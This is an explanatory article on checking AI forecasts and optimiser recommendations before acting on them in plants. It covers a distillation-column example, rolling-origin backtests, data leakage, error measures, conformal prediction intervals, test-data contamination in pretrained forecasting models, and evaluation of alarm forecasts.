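# Verification and validation of AI forecasts and recommendations before they are implemented in process optimisation

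## What is checked, and what verification and validation mean

Process optimisation means adjusting a plant, data centre or supply chain so that it delivers the same output with less energy, waste, stock or money. Engineers have used mathematical models to do this for decades. Companies now also use artificial intelligence to forecast things like next week's demand, the quality of a batch or a pump failure, and to recommend changes, such as a lower temperature, a new production schedule or a larger stock order. Verification and validation are the checks a company makes on these forecasts and recommendations before acting on them.

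Most of the AI concerned is less visible than a chatbot. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, predictive models trained on data are typically used in the systems that run equipment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used in the business systems above them.

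### One recommendation on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, the vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. If the product flow is held steady, more steam gives more reflux and a purer product, but also a bigger fuel bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers accept up to 0.50% of the heavier component in the product, which now contains 0.30%, and that the column uses 10.0 tonnes of steam an hour. The product is purer than customers require, so the plant's operators want an AI system to find out how much steam they can save.

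Flow meters, thermometers and a composition analyser record the state of the column, and software throws out implausible readings and smooths the rest. A forecasting model then predicts the flow and composition of the feed over the next few hours; here it predicts no change. Next comes the process model, meaning equations or a trained model that predict how the process responds to a change. (If the process model stays in step with live plant data, so that engineers can simulate a change before making it, they call it a digital twin.) For small moves around the current state, the model might be a single line, with $y$ the impurity in per cent and $S$ the steam in tonnes an hour:

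$$y = 0.30 + 0.20\,(10.0 - S)$$

Each tonne of steam saved per hour adds 0.20 percentage points of impurity.

An optimiser then searches for the best operating point. Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, write the general problem as

$$\max_{x,u} P(x,u,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x,u,\beta)=0,\; w(x,u,\beta)\le 0$$

where $P$ is the profit, $x$ stands for the variables the plant can set, $u$ for the quantities that follow from them, and $\beta$ for the model's parameters, which software estimates from recent measurements. The equations $h$ are the process model. The inequalities $w$ are the constraints, the limits that any answer must respect. On the column, $x$ is the steam flow, $u$ is the impurity and $\beta$ is the 0.20. If the plant keeps a margin of 0.05 below the customers' limit, the constraint is $y \le 0.45$,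 and the cheapest steam flow that satisfies it is 9.25 tonnes an hour. Had the forecast been of a harder feed, one that would push the impurity to 0.40% at the present steam flow, the same calculation would have stopped at 9.75.

The system now has a recommendation, a specific change to the process. In this case, it is to lower the steam setpoint, the target value that an automatic controller holds, from 10.0 to 9.25 tonnes. Software screens the recommendation before anything changes. In Yip and Marlin's scheme, this step compares the new optimum with the previous one and forwards only significant changes. A shift engineer then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. This recorded decision by an authorised person is called sign-off. If the engineer enters 9.6 instead, that is an override. Once the new setpoint is accepted, the steam controller closes its valve until the flow meter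 reads the target. The effect on the column remains a prediction until the column settles and the analyser shows whether the impurity has reached 0.45%.

Plants can connect an AI system to this chain in different ways. In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. In advisory mode, it recommends changes and a person decides whether to make them. In closed loop, accepted outputs go to the control system without a person approving each one. Closed loop predates the current wave of AI. In Yip and Marlin's scheme, for example, results go straight from the software check to the controllers. Where machine learning is involved, CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Later sections cover how much authority a given piece of advice should have and how a system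 qualifies to move from one mode to the next.

### The layers of control

The steam controller is the lowest of several decision layers. Each higher layer acts more slowly than the layer beneath it and sets that layer's targets. The intervals below are typical and vary from plant to plant.

| Layer | Typical interval | What it decides on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Seconds | How far to open the steam valve to hold the setpoint |
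| Supervisory control | Minutes | How to move several setpoints together so that purity and pressure stay within limits |
| Real-time optimisation | Hours | Which operating point meets the purity limit at the lowest cost |
| Planning | Days to months | How much product to make, and from which feed |

Real-time optimisation, the source of the steam recommendation, repeatedly calculates the most profitable or efficient setpoints from current plant data. Yip and Marlin treat the case in which the optimiser runs at intervals much longer than the controllers need to settle the process. A steady-state model, which ignores the transition between operating points, is then sufficient. The lower layers cannot check whether a target from above is sound, so a basic controller will hold a bad setpoint as exactly as a good one.

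The table above sorts decisions. Plants also use a second scheme, the Purdue model, to sort equipment and networks. It runs from sensors and valves (level 0) through local controllers, supervisory systems and site-wide systems (levels 1 to 3) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). CISA gives examples of AI at each level. At level 1, some controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally. At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble in supervisory data. CISA places predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators at level 3. The steam recommendation would therefore normally start at level 3 and take effect at levels 1 and 0, so it has to be checked somewhere along that path.

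The safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a set limit is crossed. On the column, it might cut off the steam if the pressure rises too high. The optimiser cannot change that limit. Anyone who wants to change it must go through management of change, the plant's formal procedure for reviewing and authorising changes to equipment, limits or operating methods. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

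The safety system does not protect against every bad recommendation, however. Less steam normally moves the column away from a high-pressure trip, so the product could be out of specification for a whole shift without triggering the safety system, even if that system is working correctly.

### Two words with several meanings

The main engineering standard for verification and validation is IEEE 1012-2024, which IEEE (2025), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, published in August 2025. Under the standard, verification determines whether development products "conform to the requirements" of the activity that produced them, and validation determines whether the product "satisfies its intended use and user needs". The standard sets different requirements for different integrity levels, so that the effort can match what is at stake. It applies to bought-in and reused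 components as well as new ones, so buying an optimiser from a vendor does not remove the need for verification and validation.

ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management, makes the same distinction. Its 2015 edition, as quoted by NIST, the US standards institute, defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a product meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". *What Is the Difference Between Verification and Validation in ISO?*, an explainer by the consultancy CertBetter, gives the matching definition of verification as confirmation by objective evidence that specified requirements have been met. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition and changed some definitions, so a contract that borrows the wording should name the edition. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, has a nearly identical rule for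 design work, in which verification compares design outputs with input requirements and validation checks whether the resulting product can do its intended job.

For AI advice in a plant, verification means checking that a model, calculation or recommendation meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is good enough for its intended use in the real process.

The column shows how far apart the two can be. An engineer verifying the recommendation would confirm that the software read the right sensors, that 9.25 tonnes really is the lowest steam flow satisfying the constraint, and that the units and limits match the specification. All of that is in order. But suppose the true response of the column is 0.40 percentage points per tonne, twice what the model assumes. At 9.25 tonnes the impurity will be

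$$0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.60\%$$

and the product is unsaleable. The calculation is correct and the model is wrong, so the recommendation passes verification and fails validation.

Yip and Marlin divide the error of an optimisation system into offset and variability. Offset is the gap between the plant's true optimum and the optimum that a noise-free model predicts. Variability is the scatter that measurement noise and fast disturbances add to the answer. The column's error is offset, so neither more careful arithmetic nor cleaner measurements at the present operating point would have helped. Filtering the readings reduces the scatter but does not change the 0.20. In their own case study, a simulated reactor, they assume that the model has the right structure, so their results provide evidence about handling noise and uncertain parameters but little about models with the wrong structure.

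The same distinction can be applied to a maintenance example in CISA's guidance, although CISA does not apply it there. A fictional company wants AI that detects generator failures 30 days ahead, and its success metrics are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Verification would check whether the warnings come 30 days ahead, and validation would check whether downtime falls. Downtime might not fall even if every warning came on time, for instance because spare parts take 60 days to arrive.

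Industries use these words differently. Weather forecasters call comparing forecasts with what happened verification, which is much closer to validation as defined above. In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers use to choose between versions of a model, and a good score on it is far from enough to show that the model is fit for use in a plant. Simulation engineers use verification to mean checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Drug manufacturers speak of validating a whole production process, and control engineers of validating a single sensor reading. When a vendor describes a system as validated, it is therefore worth asking what was compared, and with what.

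AI standards do not yet settle what verification and validation mean for industrial plants. CISA notes that current international AI standards are broadly aligned to office and business IT. NIST has outlined a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which it aims to take to the international committee on AI standards.

### The model, the output and the decision procedure

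"We checked the AI" can refer to at least three objects, and a check on one of them is poor evidence about the others.

Engineers check the model before release by testing its predictions against data it has not seen and, ideally, against small, deliberate changes to the real process. A draft ISO/IEC standard on robustness divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, with validation and verification before deployment and monitoring and re-evaluation afterwards. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then in live production. Re-evaluation is necessary because of drift, a change in the process or its data that makes an earlier validation less reliable. For example, a good model may become poor within months if the column's trays foul.

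Every output needs its own check, because a sound model can still produce a bad recommendation. This can happen when an analyser freezes and the software keeps reading the same impurity value, a fault that release tests would not reveal. For its maintenance system, CISA suggests checking individual outputs with a statistical monitor that flags outlying predictions. A recommendation can also be within every limit and still come from a model that should not have been released, as the 9.25 tonnes recommendation did.

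The decision procedure includes the sensors, model, optimiser, screens, the engineer who signs off, and the controllers. The 1998 edition of IEEE's standard already included operators and users in the context in which engineers should assess software. CISA warns that operators of AI systems may misread an output, lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed, or tire of false alarms. If a column's night shift approved every recommendation unread and its day shift rejected every one, the plant would have no working safeguard at night and no savings by day, even if the model and its individual outputs were excellent. Testing the procedure therefore means comparing steam use and product quality over months of operation with what they would have been without it.

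### Why an accurate forecast is not enough

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee sound recommendations, as the column's faulty 0.20 illustrates. Suppose the AI learned it from two years of records in which operators raised the steam whenever a difficult feed arrived. Difficult feeds raise the impurity and extra steam lowers it, so in the records the two effects partly cancel and steam looks weaker than it is. The model will still predict the impurity well as long as the operators keep to this habit, and it will score well on unseen data from the same period. But a recommendation depends on what happens if someone cuts the steam while the feed stays the same. That breaks the habit, and the records contain few such cases.

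A forecast can also be accurate about the process and still support a poor decision, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose steam costs €30 a tonne, so the cut saves €22.50 an hour. The column makes 20 tonnes of product an hour, and reprocessing product that is out of specification costs €50 a tonne. An hour of bad product then costs €1,000, or about 44 hours of savings, so the cut pays only if the chance of going out of specification stays below 2.25%. If a model is right 95% of the times it predicts that the product will meet specification, acting on that prediction would lose €27.50 an hour on average.

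Fault forecasting has a related problem when faults are rare. CISA advises plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. If a machine develops a fault on 1 day in 100, and a model catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy days, then over 1,000 days the model will raise about 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. The model is right on about 95% of days, but if the plant stopped the machine at every alarm, about five out of six stops would be needless.

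An inaccurate forecast can also lead to a sound recommendation. If the column's model had the correct slope but its impurity forecast were off by 0.03 points, the error would fall within the 0.05 margin and the recommendation would stand. How accurate a forecast must be depends on the decision it is used for, so a plant cannot set a sensible pass mark until it knows how it will use the forecast.

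## Validating the forecast

The plant with the distillation column needs enough product in its tank each morning to supply that day's customers. Suppose it has two years of daily collection records and a model that forecasts collections for the coming week. Before relying on the forecast, an engineer can calculate how large the model's errors would have been in the past and what they would have cost. The plant's figures below are again invented.

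### The rolling-origin backtest

A backtest runs a model on old data as if the outcome were still unknown. The forecast origin is the last day whose data the model may use, and the horizon is the number of days ahead. In a rolling-origin backtest, the engineer repeats the forecast from many origins:

1. Put the origin at the end of week 52 and hide everything later.
2. Fit the model to weeks 1 to 52.
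3. Forecast each of the next seven days.
4. Uncover week 53 and record the seven errors.
5. Move the origin forward a week and repeat until the records run out.

Hyndman, in *tsCV*, the manual page of a backtesting function, writes each error as

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$$

where $t$ is the origin, $h$ the horizon, $y$ the actual value and $\hat{y}$ the forecast. The 104 weeks yield 52 errors at each horizon from one day to seven.

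Forecast errors are best assessed separately for each horizon. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that forecasts one step ahead and 400 steps ahead can differ in how accurate they can be, which inputs help and which methods work. If the plant fixes its production two days ahead, the relevant errors are those of the two-day-ahead forecasts.

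A quicker test uses a single origin, such as the end of week 103, and scores only the forecast for the following week. That gives one error per horizon, and the week might be unusual, such as Christmas week. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or sudden change of level in a single test period can make a poor model look better than a good one.

The backtest should run the model as the plant will. The training data can grow with each new week (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest week (a rolling window). The engineer can refit the model before each forecast or only feed it the new data. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, people usually refit traditional statistical models each time but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. If the plant will retrain once a year, a backtest with weekly retraining will probably overstate the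 model's accuracy. If planners adjust the forecast before using it, the engineer should score the adjusted figures too.

### How future information leaks in

Leakage means that a model's inputs or training data contain information that was not yet available at the forecast origin. It makes the model perform better in the backtest than it will in live use, and it is easy to cause by accident.

Preparing the data before splitting them is a common cause of later information leaking into the training data. If an engineer scales all demand figures by the highest value in the two years, and that value occurred in week 90, then the scaled training figure for week 52 already reflects it. Smoothing the whole series has the same effect, because each smoothed value mixes in later ones. Hewamalage and colleagues advise splitting the data first, then basing the scaling and smoothing on the training part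 only.

Timing causes subtler leaks. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a day-ahead model that uses totals for the whole day. It cannot run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it covers. In a plant, a laboratory result may carry the time of the sample, 08:00, although it arrived at 14:00. A backtest may use the measured temperature when the live system will have only a weather forecast. Someone may also have corrected the records later. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for strictly using the version of the data that existed at the forecast origin, not a later revision.

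Standard cross-validation in machine learning shuffles the data and tests on random pieces, so the model trains on days after the ones it predicts. Hewamalage and colleagues accept this for models that use only a series' own recent values, provided that their errors show no pattern over time. In all other cases, keeping the data in chronological order is safer.

Rolling-origin tests move data from the test set into the training set by design, so outsiders find it hard to verify that the software does this correctly. But the engineer can replace every value after the origin with nonsense and run the forecast again. If the forecast changes, it is using later data. This check catches errors in data preparation, but it will not catch the 08:00 laboratory result, because that result's time stamp is misleading.

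### A baseline and two error measures

An average error of 24 tonnes a day is hard to judge without a baseline forecast to compare it with. For demand with a weekly pattern, the usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same day last week. For a series with no pattern, the baseline repeats the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, repeating the last value is the best possible forecast, and any model that appears to do better was lucky. A forecast that only copies yesterday's value can still look very good on a chart, because it follows the real curve one day late.

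Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, built the comparison into the measure itself. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's average error by the baseline's average error on the training data. In its seasonal form it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |e_k|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

where $K$ is the number of test errors, $n$ the length of the training data and $m$ the season, here seven days. Hyndman and Koehler wanted it to replace older measures that break down in common situations. Percentage errors, for example, explode when actual demand is close to zero. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran into this with food sales at Walmart and relied on other measures.

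If the seasonal naive forecast was off by 30 tonnes on average in the training data and the model is off by 24 in the backtest, the MASE is 0.80. The model may still be worse than the baseline, because the 30 comes from the training period. If demand was calmer in the test year, the baseline might have been off by only 20 there. The engineer should run the baseline through the same backtest. A small difference between the two may be due to chance, and Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, shows that MASE fits the standard statistical tests for equal accuracy, while various other measures do not.

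MASE averages absolute errors, so it favours forecasts of the median, the value that demand is as likely to exceed as to fall below. This can be a problem. Suppose a spare part leaves the store on two days in five. Its median daily demand is zero, so a forecast of zero every day gets the best possible MASE, and a store that followed it would never stock the part. Squared errors favour the mean instead, but are more sensitive to a few large misses.

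The pinball loss, or quantile loss, rewards whichever quantile the planner asks for. (The 0.9 quantile is the value that demand stays below 90% of the time.) Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Forecast Critic*, write it as

$$QL_q(y,\hat{y}) = q\,\max(y-\hat{y},0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat{y}-y,0)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and a forecast of 500 tonnes, the loss is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ if demand is 520 and $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ if demand is 480. Because a forecast that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, the average loss is lowest when demand exceeds the forecast 10% of the time. At $q = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and the loss is half the absolute error.

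### Prediction intervals and coverage

A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and its coverage is the share of outcomes it did contain. The engineer has to check the interval's width as well as its coverage, since an interval from 0 to 10,000 tonnes would never miss. Overall coverage can also hide poor coverage on particular days. If the interval contains demand on 95% of days from Tuesday to Sunday but on only 60% of Mondays, its overall coverage is exactly 90%, yet the plant faces demand outside the interval on two Mondays in five.

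Split conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to calculate an interval around its forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the method. The engineer takes, say, 99 days that were not used to fit the model and calculates the absolute error on each. The 90th smallest error is the half-width of a 90% interval. If that error is 41 tonnes and tomorrow's forecast is 480 tonnes, the interval runs from 439 to 521 tonnes.

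Tomorrow's error will be the hundredth. If it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order of size, it has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the others. For $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the coverage is

$$\frac{\lceil n(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 90/100. With only 20 errors it is 18/21, or about 86%, so short records give slightly less than they promise. The formula does not depend on whether the model is any good. A bad model simply gets wide intervals.

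The interval's coverage depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the errors, including tomorrow's, were equally likely to occur in any order. Time series usually violate this assumption because demand grows, a large customer leaves, or bad days come in clusters. If the 99 past errors come from a quiet summer, the interval will be too narrow in a busy autumn, and the problem will not be visible in the calculation.

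Gibbs and Candès correct for this by adjusting the interval after every outcome. They replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. They use $\gamma = 0.005$. With a 10% target, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. One miss therefore balances nine hits. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They plotted four on which fixed intervals had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, and found that the adaptive method held up on all 12.

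Their guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it applies to the long run. With these settings, the gap between the actual and intended miss rate after $T$ forecasts is at most $181/T$. This bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 forecasts, which is about two years of hourly forecasts or 50 years of daily ones. That is the worst case, and a larger step shortens it but makes the intervals less steady. Still, a week with five misses would lower $\alpha_t$ only from 0.100 to 0.0785, so a plant that forecasts once a day would probably need a step larger than 0.005. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the original one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The method can also meet the target with intervals that are no use to a planner. If $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, the next interval is infinitely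 wide and so certain to cover the outcome.

### The cost of acting on the forecast

The planner still has to decide how much product to have in the tank. Suppose each tonne short costs €30, because the plant must buy it elsewhere, and each surplus tonne costs €10 in storage. Raising the stock by one tonne saves €30 if demand exceeds the present level and costs €10 if it does not. It pays to keep raising the stock until these balance. With $b$ for the shortage cost, $h$ for the surplus cost and $F(Q)$ for the probability that demand is at or below the stock $Q$, the balance is

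$$b\,(1-F(Q)) = h\,F(Q), \quad \text{so} \quad F(Q) = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

This fraction, the critical ratio, is $30/40 = 0.75$ here, so the best stock level is the 0.75 quantile of the demand forecast. *OMGPT* (2025), a paper on learning such decisions from data, gives the same rule for a shortage cost of 1, where the quantile is $1/(1+h)$.

Suppose the forecast gives ten equally likely values for tomorrow, from 440 to 530 tonnes in steps of 10. Stocking the mean, 485 tonnes, costs an average of €500 a day. Stocking the 0.75 quantile, 510 tonnes, lowers that average to €370, so the plant saves 26% by using the quantile instead of the mean of the same forecast.

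Each day's cost is exactly $b+h$ times the pinball loss at the critical ratio, which is 0.75 for these costs, so a planner who faces them should choose the model with the lowest pinball loss at 0.75. This may not be the model with the lowest MASE, because a model can be very accurate on ordinary days but poor on the peaks that cause the shortages.

In a small example with real data, Marik and colleagues compared seven forecasting methods on one food department of Walmart's Californian stores over a 28-day test period. They used each forecast directly as the order. Each surplus item cost 1 and each missing item cost 2, 5 or 10. The two best methods were neural networks: an LSTM, which processes a series step by step, and a temporal CNN, which applies filters across a stretch of it.

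| Per product and day | LSTM | Temporal CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 1.243 | 1.293 |
| Average surplus | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Average shortage | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Cost if a missing item costs 2 | 1.858 | 1.888 |
| Cost if a missing item costs 5 | 3.704 | 3.674 |
| Cost if a missing item costs 10 | 6.781 | 6.652 |

The LSTM has a lower average error than the CNN but costs more at the two higher shortage costs. This is because the CNN's forecasts are a little too high on average, which is the cheaper mistake when shortages are expensive, as the surplus and shortage rows show. Those rows are calculated from the published errors and costs. The two models cost the same at a shortage cost of about 3.5.

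The differences are below 2% and come from 28 days in one department, so they are weak evidence that the CNN is the better model. Adding a small margin to the LSTM's forecasts might have achieved the same result. Both sets of orders also left more than a third of demand unmet, because neither was set at the 0.83 quantile, which is optimal for costs of 1 and 5. A fairer test would convert each model's forecast into its best order before comparing costs, and Marik and colleagues list quantile forecasts as future work.

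Unstable forecasts and incomplete demand records are two further problems that are easy to miss. If the forecast for Friday changes on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, the planner may have to revise the schedule each time. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) illustrates this with a supplier who orders three periods ahead and can later pay extra to add units or pay a penalty to cancel them. Two equally accurate models can then lead to different costs because one changes its forecasts more often. Demand records are incomplete when the tank runs empty, because they show only what customers collected, which may be less than they wanted. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses this case, in which past stock levels limit the demand that is recorded. A forecast trained and tested on such records can score well and still lead to the same shortages again.

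### Pretrained models and their test data

Until recently, a plant that wanted a machine-learning forecast had to train a model on its own history. A pretrained time-series model has already been trained on many series from many fields, so it can forecast a new one without further training. This is called zero-shot forecasting. *Chronos-2* (2025) introduced one such model and reported that it outperformed the previous leaders on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from 55 datasets. Skill scores on another benchmark, fev-bench, measure how much a model reduces the scaled error compared with a baseline. A later paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), reports a score of 35.5% for the model (95% confidence interval 31.6 to 39.5). Its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, scores 26.5% (22.5 to 30.5).

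These gains are real on average, but a plant may not see them on its own data, partly because the models may have been trained on the data used to test them. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Overlap between training and test data is hard to find because people rename, rescale and redistribute the same data. One Australian electricity dataset was used to train some models and as supposedly unseen test data for others.

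The effect of test data leaking into a model's training data varies a lot. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment by Aksu and colleagues that compared two versions of the Moirai model, one trained on data that included 0.1% of the test set and one trained on none of it. The contaminated version's percentage error was 8 points lower on short horizons and 29 points lower on long ones. The reduction was greatest for the largest models, at 34 points on average, and was 4 points for the smallest. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Meyer and colleagues say that the effect of contamination has so far proved significant only in isolated cases.

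A model can have an unfair advantage even if it has never trained on the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro after training only on bus, road and train traffic. The average error was 248 when the training data included the test period and 439 when it ended before the test period. The other traffic had moved with the metro, so training data from the test period contained much of the information needed to forecast metro passenger numbers.

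Almost every series in the Madrid test was related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the 2020 crash. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 reduced the average error up to the start of May from 217 to 190, with improvement in eight of ten runs. After that, the models trained with and without the extra data did about equally well. The index values that leaked information made up about 1,600 of the more than 205,000 training observations, or less than 1%.

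Public benchmarks cannot fully rule out that a model has trained on the test data. *fev-bench* (2025) relies on developers to report such overlap, because detecting it automatically remains an open research problem. A suspiciously low error does not prove overlap either, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that it often means only that the series is smooth or that the model generalises well. *Chronos-2* (2025) refers readers who want strictly zero-shot figures to a separate version of the model, trained only on artificial data, rather than to its main results.

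A plant has an advantage over a benchmark designer because its own records were probably never public, so a pretrained model is unlikely to have been trained on them. The Madrid problem remains, however. If the model was trained on public weather and electricity data up to last December, a backtest on last year's demand may be too favourable. Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This could reduce the plant's test data from a year to a few months, perhaps without a winter. The plant may have to start with those months and collect the rest in shadow mode.

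Pretrained models also have specific weaknesses that a benchmark average hides. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2 on very simple artificial series. In one test, the target was random noise, and the model also received a second series that revealed the target's next values in advance. When the noise was normally distributed, the model's error was the same as if it had predicted the average, with or without the second series. It did reproduce the target when given a copy of it as a known future input. This matters for plants because an upstream sensor often indicates what will happen downstream. Real signals are less artificial than pure noise, so the model may still use such a sensor, and an engineer can check this by running the backtest with and without it.

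### Language models as reviewers

A backtest measures a model's average performance, so it cannot catch a single absurd forecast caused by a later data fault. A retailer with millions of products cannot have people check every forecast either. Bhan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether language models could do this checking. Their system, The Forecast Critic, gives a language model a chart of past values and the new forecast and prompts it to judge whether the forecast is reasonable.

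Bhan and colleagues began with artificial series and spoiled half of the forecasts by shifting them, changing their trend, stretching them in time or adding spikes. On a mixture of these faults, the best of five language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.88, and a human expert reached 0.97. (F1 combines the share of bad forecasts a reviewer catches with the share of its objections that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The faults were deliberately obvious, because only the worst three quarters of the spoiled forecasts were kept. The language models found wrong trends easily but had trouble with forecasts stretched or compressed in time.

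Bhan and colleagues then added information about sales promotions. The best score was 0.84, and every model did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast left out an upcoming promotion. This weakness is serious because leaving a promotion out of the forecast can result in empty shelves.

In early trials, the language models flagged the vast majority of forecasts, so Bhan and colleagues instructed them to flag only obvious errors. On 1,000 real forecasts of Walmart sales, the share flagged then ranged from 2% to almost 40%, depending on the model. The median error score of the flagged forecasts was between 17% and 74% higher than that of the others, but all five models also failed to flag some very inaccurate forecasts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although in this test the newer Claude models did worse than the older one.

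Judging forecasts by their appearance is also unreliable because, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn, the best possible forecast can look wrong. For a series that moves at random, the best forecast is a flat line, which no real series would follow. One of the objections that Bhan and colleagues present as correct was that a forecast failed to show the volatility of past sales. But a good central forecast should be smoother than the sales, and the width of the interval should reflect their volatility. A language model that objects to smoothness could push planners towards worse forecasts, so its objections are better used to prompt a person to review the forecast than to change it automatically.

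### Forecasting events

Some forecasts are about whether something will happen, such as a pump failure or a high-pressure alarm. A hit is a warning that an event follows, a miss is an event without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning without an event. Two ratios summarise them:

$$\text{share of events caught} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

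Either ratio is easy to improve at the expense of the other, because a system that warns all the time misses no events. Lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, has to be longer than operators need to respond. The engineer should fix the counting rules before the test starts. For example, a warning might count as a hit only if the alarm follows within 5 to 30 minutes, and repeated warnings about the same problem might count once. Without such rules, almost any warning can be counted as a hit afterwards if someone waits long enough.

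TotalEnergies is piloting Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The pilot covers the delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. In preliminary results reported by BIC Magazine, the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm.

BIC Magazine reports five correct warnings, given an average of 12 minutes ahead, but leaves out most of what a plant would need to judge the system. It does not state how many events the system missed, so the five could be all that occurred or five out of fifty. It also omits the length of the trial and the number of false alarms. Operators who had received two hundred false alarms along with the five correct warnings would probably have stopped paying attention. The 12-minute average could mean five warnings of 12 minutes each,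 or warnings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 minutes. If operators need ten minutes to respond, all five warnings would have been in time in the first case, but only two in the second.

There is also no baseline. A simple rule might have done as well, such as a warning whenever the pressure is rising fast enough to reach its limit within 15 minutes. When Honeywell released the product in April 2026, Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave a lower average of 5 to 10 minutes across pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. The difference may reflect different units, more events or another way of counting, but it is impossible to say which without the counts.

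In any live trial of an alarm forecast, if operators act on a warning and no alarm follows, the engineer cannot tell from the records whether the warning prevented the alarm or was false. Running the forecast in shadow mode for a period avoids this problem because nobody acts on the warnings, so the engineer can count hits, misses and false alarms directly.

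## Checking the data, the process model and the optimiser

A good demand forecast shows how much product the distillation plant should make, but the steam setpoint also depends on live measurements, the process model and the optimiser's search. The figures for the column and the other small examples below are again invented.

### Steady-state detection

The model describes the column after it has settled. Suppose an operator cuts the steam by 0.25 tonnes an hour and the impurity starts to rise from 0.30% towards 0.40%. If the software updates the model when the analyser reads 0.36%, it calculates a slope of 0.06/0.25 = 0.24 points per tonne, although the true slope is 0.40. Real-time optimisation with a steady-state model therefore has to wait until a statistical test indicates that the plant has settled.

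A common test compares two estimates of the scatter in recent readings. In simplified form, for $n$ readings $y_i$ with mean $\bar{y}$, it is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i-\bar{y})^2}{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{i=2}^{n} (y_i-y_{i-1})^2}$$

A drift raises the numerator of $R$ much more than the denominator, which depends only on the jumps from one reading to the next. Pure noise gives an $R$ of about 1. Take the impurity readings 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38. In that order they rise, and $R$ is 5. In the order 0.34, 0.30, 0.38, 0.32, 0.36 they have the same mean and spread, but $R$ is only 0.6. The software treats the plant as steady if $R$ is below a threshold, which an engineer has to choose.

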